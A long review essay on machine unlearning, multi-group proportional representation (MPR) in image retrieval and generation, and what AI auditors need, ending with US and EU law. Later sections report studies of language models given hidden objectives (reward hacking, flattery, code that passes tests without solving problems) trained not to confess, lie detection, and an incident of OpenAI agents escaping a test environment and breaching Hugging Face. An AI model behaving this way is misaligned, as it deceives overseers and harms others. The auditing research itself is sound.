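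Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot be a general solution for generative AI. They distinguish removing data's influence from a model from suppressing certain outputs. Most methods for generative models only suppress outputs, so the information may remain in the model. Conversely, removing data may not prevent the model from producing the same information. A model retrained without a woman's records might still infer her health status from what it learned about similar people and from details a user types in. It can also be unclear what to remove. For example, a man's request to delete photos of him might or might not cover family photos, or photos where he is in the background.

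Little of this counts against *Fair Machine Unlearning* in the setting it covers. In a table of loan applicants, each row belongs to one person, and a model that outputs only yes or no cannot reproduce anyone's address. The objection applies when somebody cites such results as evidence that data can be removed from a chatbot. Even for the loan model, regulators would have to decide whether approximate removal is enough and how small ε must be.

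The law may sometimes accept suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Still, a developer should not present suppression as removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined set of data. Many tests of language models instead check whether the model stops giving the right answer. A model that refuses every question would do very well on such a test, but it would behave quite differently from a retrained model.

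Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show that a model's outputs can misleadingly suggest it has forgotten private information. They trained a language model to memorize invented personal details of 400 people, then applied five unlearning methods to part of the data. After one method, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers, with full access to the model, still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten. They found similar but less striking problems with other methods.

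Tests on models that handle both images and text have a related flaw. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that without fresh examples, these tests can't show whether a model has forgotten a concept or only learned to fail on particular examples. Their more careful tests of existing methods challenged conclusions from earlier benchmarks. Removal is harder to verify when a model is part of a larger system. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone cannot establish that information has been removed from external stores, such as an agent's memory, or that it will stay gone after later updates. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's persistent challenges.

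An auditor could reasonably ask the developer of a simple credit model to report ε, δ and the equalized-odds gap after each batch of deletions. For a large language model, a claim of unlearning deserves much less trust unless the developer compares the result with a model retrained without the data. If retraining is too expensive, "suppression" is a more accurate term than "unlearning".

### Measuring representation across many groups

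Oesterling's work on representation concerns a model's outputs, starting with image search, whereas deletion concerns the data that go into a model. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kay, Matuszek and Munson that women made up 10% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" in 2015, although 28% of American CEOs were women.

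Counting men and women is easy, but a set of results can look balanced on gender and on race while leaving out whole combinations of the two. Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR) looks for the group whose share is furthest from its share in a reference population:

MPR(C, R, Q) = sup over c in C of | (1/k) Σ c(x) − E_Q[c(X)] |

R is the set of k results, and the sum runs over them. Q is the reference population, and C is a collection of functions that each describe a group. If a function c gives 1 to every Black woman and 0 to everyone else, the first term is the share of Black women in the results and the second is their share in the reference population. The supremum, written "sup", is in effect the largest gap between the two terms over all the functions in C.

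Suppose a reference population is split equally among white women, white men, Black women and Black men, and a search returns ten photos, five of white women and five of Black men. Half the people in the photos are women and half are Black, as in the population, so checking gender or race alone would reveal no problem. But Black women should make up 25% of the results and make up none, a gap of 0.25. White men are also missing, and the other two groups are each 0.25 over their share, so MPR over these four groups is 0.25.

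That number depends on how the auditor sets up the measure. The paper usually codes membership as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, which would double the gap to 0.5. The choice of C matters even more, because a linear function adds separate points for gender and race and so cannot single out Black women. With only linear functions in C, the ten photos would score zero. Including decision trees that split on both attributes would reveal the problem.

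A richer C needs a larger reference sample to give reliable estimates. The number of attribute combinations also grows quickly. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) mention a case in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* where 27 attributes produce over 7 billion groups. Nobody could measure them all separately, so an auditor has to use simpler functions and accept that these will miss some groups.

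### Retrieving a representative set

The 2024 paper also introduces an algorithm, MOPR, that searches for relevant results while keeping MPR below a chosen limit ρ. It works in a loop:

1. Choose the k images most similar to the query.
2. Find the group function with the largest gap between the results and the reference population.
3. If the gap exceeds ρ, add a rule that limits it to ρ, and choose again under all the rules so far.
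4. Stop when no gap exceeds ρ, or after a set number of rounds.

This avoids writing a rule for every possible group in advance. The method may miss the best solution when ρ is very small.

The researchers tested MOPR on UTKFace, a collection of photos of faces, with ten searches for occupations and 50 results per search. The goal was equal representation, so each of the ten combinations of gender and race should have made up 10% of the results. They compared it with ordinary search by similarity and with MMR, which picks images one at a time to balance relevance against variety. The figures are average percentages:

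| Method | Men | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Other | Smallest and largest of the ten combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 67.8 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 and 21.2 |
| MMR | 64.6 | 45.0 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 and 28.8 |
| MOPR | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 and 13.0 |

MOPR clearly did best. The paper describes it as achieving exactly equal representation, which is true for gender and race separately but not for their combinations. Asian men made up 13% of the results and Asian women 7%, probably because the group functions were linear, as in the paper's main experiments, and so could not detect the difference.

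In tests on three photo collections, MOPR also lost less relevance than competing methods for the same improvement in representation. The comparison with the strongest competing method is less certain because the researchers had to use MMR to approximate a key component that the method's developers had not released.

### From search results to generated images

Jung and colleagues apply the same measure to models that generate images from text, and use it to retrain one of them, Stable Diffusion. Correcting only the worst gap at each step doesn't work well, because the model may improve on gender, move on to race and lose its progress on gender. So the training procedure keeps a record of recent images and recent worst groups, and trains on them together.

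For prompts naming occupations such as chef and housekeeper, average MPR over gender, age and race fell from 1.89 to 0.25. Only the comparison between scores is informative, because they do not run from 0 to 1. The best earlier method reached 0.44. Another, FairDiffusion, cut the score for gender alone from 1.18 to 0.27 but still scored 1.32 on all three attributes, so a model can pass a check on gender and still fail one that also covers age and race. A standard score for how well images match their prompts fell only from 0.31 to 0.30.

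### Who chooses the reference population

Every MPR score depends on the reference population, so the same model can score well against one reference and badly against another. Jung and colleagues asked for pictures of a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six original programmers were all women. FairDiffusion scored an almost perfect 0.03 against a reference of half men and half women, but 0.32 against Google's top 100 images for the same phrase, which mostly showed women. Google's Gemini made the same kind of mistake when it generated racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

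Google's images happened to be a sensible reference for ENIAC, but they would have been a poor one for "CEO" in 2015, because a model that showed 10% women would have scored perfectly on gender. The 2024 paper warns that any bias in the reference population carries over to the results, and that a company could use a good MPR score for "ethics-washing". It calls the choice of reference "inherently social and political" and recommends making it with the people the system affects.

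A company that picks its own reference and groups can probably find a combination that makes its system look fair. An auditor should choose both before seeing the results, or report scores against several references, such as equal shares and census figures. Reporting several would at least show readers how much the verdict depends on the reference, though someone still has to decide whether a search for "CEO" should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

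Auditors also need to check the labels. When photos had no labels, the researchers predicted race, age or gender using classifiers built on CLIP embeddings, and CLIP is itself biased. They suspect that errors in the predicted labels explain why MOPR could not close the gap on two of their three photo collections. The datasets also have no multiracial category. Before relying on a score, an auditor should compare a sample of the predicted labels with how the people in the photos describe themselves, where that information exists.

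## What auditors and regulators can use: access, evidence and current law

An outside auditor can use these methods only with the access and data a company provides, and a regulator should act only on reliable results. Oesterling's papers are part of a wider effort to solve both problems. That effort began with lawyers and computer scientists asking what counts as an explanation under the law.

### From legal duties to technical tests

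*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when US law requires people to explain their decisions. The requirements vary a lot. For example, a judge has to give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Required explanations usually concern particular factors: which ones mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently.

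They concluded that AI systems can generally answer such questions without revealing how they work inside. To check whether race influenced a loan decision, an investigator can change only the applicant's race and run the model again. But this test assumes that the model treats test inputs like real ones, and Slack and colleagues later showed how a company could build a model that treats them differently.

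Doshi-Velez and her co-authors expected more trouble translating raw inputs, such as pixels, into terms such as age or gender. They wanted designers to list the relevant terms in advance and train the system on labelled examples of each. SpLiCE avoids much of that labelling because CLIP already links images to words. But SpLiCE does not solve a related problem they raised. To show that a face-scanning security system ignores gender, an auditor would need two faces that differ only in gender.

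The 2017 paper also describes two alternatives to explanation, statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees, and Oesterling has worked on both. MPR provides statistical evidence, which can reveal a bias that no single case would show but cannot establish whether one person was wrongly refused. The bound on fair unlearning is a mathematical guarantee. Guarantees are the strongest form of accountability, but they require a precisely specified problem, so they can cover a linear loan model but not a chatbot.

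*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) examines which criteria in governments' checklists for buying AI systems experts can currently verify, and proposes research to close the gaps. Lakkaraju's work centres on a similar aim, and she describes her field as "trustworthy and regulatable AI". In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she says that rules in the EU and the Blueprint mention a right to explanation in some form, but that researchers lack the tools to provide it.

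She is especially wary of language models, which she calls "deceptively explainable". Doctors find the models' explanations convincing, but changing the features cited in an explanation may leave the model's answer the same. She wants policymakers and researchers to talk more, and universities to reward researchers for doing so.

Researchers and government staff meet at the Regulatable ML workshops, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Lakkaraju organized the first in 2023 with Jiaqi Ma, a co-author of *Fair Machine Unlearning*, and others. NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML* page does not list Oesterling as an organizer that year, but the programme of Regulatable ML (2024) lists him as a student organizer and reviewer. Speakers and panellists in 2024 included staff from the US standards institute NIST and from government bodies in Singapore and Canada. Their attendance shows interest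 in the field but is not evidence that any regulator uses Oesterling's methods. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) invited work on third-party audits and on tests modelled on the EU's AI Act.

### How much access an audit needs

Oesterling's methods differ greatly in what they require from a company:

| Method | What it needs | What an auditor can learn from queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Image embeddings, and the matching text model to embed the vocabulary | Nothing, if a private model returns only its answers |
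| Annotator policy models | Texts with one annotator's labels | The annotator's apparent rules, if the annotator is a model that accepts new texts |
| Fair unlearning | The model's weights, its training data, the records to delete, and noise added during the original training | The equalized-odds gap, given people's groups and true outcomes, but not whether the data's influence is gone |
| MPR | A set of results, group labels or embeddings, and a reference population | The full score |

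SpLiCE is easier to use if the developer has built on a public version of CLIP, because the auditor can then compute the embeddings without the developer's help. But the word lists would describe only what CLIP represents. The auditor would still need access to the developer's own classifier to find out what it does with those embeddings.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model. With the model's weights, they could attack it more effectively, study its internal workings and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it lets an auditor observe how the system would behave in practice. These positions are compatible, because the minimum may not be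 enough for every audit.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what different audits need by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For auditors above a certain size, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. So a company can keep its weights secret and still allow a good fairness audit, including one that uses MPR or equalized odds, if it permits enough queries.

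The second task involved a dishonest company that sometimes reported the model's answer for a different input. Auditors who saw only the final decisions did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), however many queries they made. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, its last hidden layer 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. Even with full access, the average AUC was only about 0.7. The models were also tiny, with five inputs each, but the result supports Casper and colleagues in cases where an auditor has reason to suspect bad faith.

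In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, they reached an AUC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. But access did not produce a general lie detector. Even for auditors with the most data and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

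In practice, investigators may get far less access than any of this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

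### Does interpretability help auditors?

Even auditors with full access may not benefit from interpretability tools. In a well-known experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

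The experiment provides little evidence about interpretability, although it is often cited as evidence for access. Training data can reveal an objective without any analysis of the model's internals, and the experiment involved only four teams and one model.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to instil the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

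With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No interpretability tool did as well overall. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

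Sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that compete with SpLiCE, brought little benefit overall. They helped in one case, on a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16 by pointing it towards questions about AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder correctly highlighted features about programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. So part of the difficulty is using the evidence, and better agents may do more with the same tools.

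The best black-box tools need more access than a public chat window gives. They need control over the raw text that the model receives, which many commercial services do not allow. An auditor could reasonably ask for that control before asking for the model's weights.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when interpretability adds anything to questioning a model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those facts. Some models also learned to state their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited facts that played no part in the decision. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the others.

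When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that estimate each input's effect on the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the less useful tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones drove the decision.

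Neither test included SpLiCE, but its word lists have the same weakness unless the classifier runs on them. This is another reason to build classifiers that run on these lists.

Other evidence suggests that access to weights can matter less than expected. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which a language model with a calculation tool audited simulated networks equally well with and without their weights. However, all these experiments used planted rules or behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the target model and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. For now, auditors of language models should probably improve their questioning first and use interpretability mainly to find leads.

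### How long an audit result stays valid

A fairness audit can give different results even if the model and the data stay the same. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, changed only how computers performed a model's calculations. This had very little effect on overall verdicts. Slightly less precise arithmetic changed about 40 of one language model's 204,204 decisions, and no verdict changed under the tests the researchers had specified in advance. But which people were affected depended on which of two types of graphics chip was used, and that would matter to an applicant whose score was near the cut-off.

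Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had a larger effect. After compression, one model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its equalized-odds gap fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394, which changed its result from a fail to a pass under a limit of 0.05. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that compression made the model fairer, because the change in the gap was within sampling error. Auditors should therefore test the version that customers use and report how close each result is to the limit.

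The choice of statistical method can matter more. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap between two groups' true positive rates. It computed the margin of error from the same data in two standard ways, which gave intervals of the same width but in different positions. The first method reached 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The second reached 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that the gap had shrunk.

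The share of wrong answers among firm conclusions rose from about 4% to 10%. A company could choose the second method for its more definite results, so an auditor should set the method in advance. Ceross and Zhu also want results for each group, since a gap can shrink just because the model got worse for the better-served group.

Audit results also go out of date when a provider changes its model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He audited four models in September 2025. When he returned a year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still offered under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

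Founders from elite universities still received more investment in every run, including those with the replacement models. An old audit could therefore be right about the direction of a bias but wrong about its size, and a legal limit depends on the size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases Facchini could check. He recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating audits whenever the model changes. The same should apply to MPR scores and to annotator policy models fitted to a commercial language model.

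### What US and EU rules require

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had cited the non-binding Blueprint as a step to build on. Neither document gives an auditor a federal standard to enforce.

Some narrower duties still apply, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement that a lender that refuses a loan give the applicant specific reasons, whatever model it uses. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Facchini's findings suggest that a year is too long for tools that rely on a provider's language model. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so they do not require interpretability.

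The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. If an organization relies on such a system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

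Under the 2024 text of the Act, both articles would start to apply to these uses on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027. A delay could also affect Article 86, because it depends on the same high-risk category. Anyone planning an audit should therefore take the dates from the Act's current consolidated text.

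None of these rules requires a concept-level explanation. A SpLiCE word list would not satisfy Article 86 by itself, because it describes an image, not the main elements of a decision. Oesterling's fairness measures may fit the Act more easily. Ceross and Zhu point out that Articles 9 and 72 provide for continuing risk management and for monitoring after a system goes on the market, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could report equalized-odds gaps or MPR scores as part of that monitoring without explaining any individual decision.
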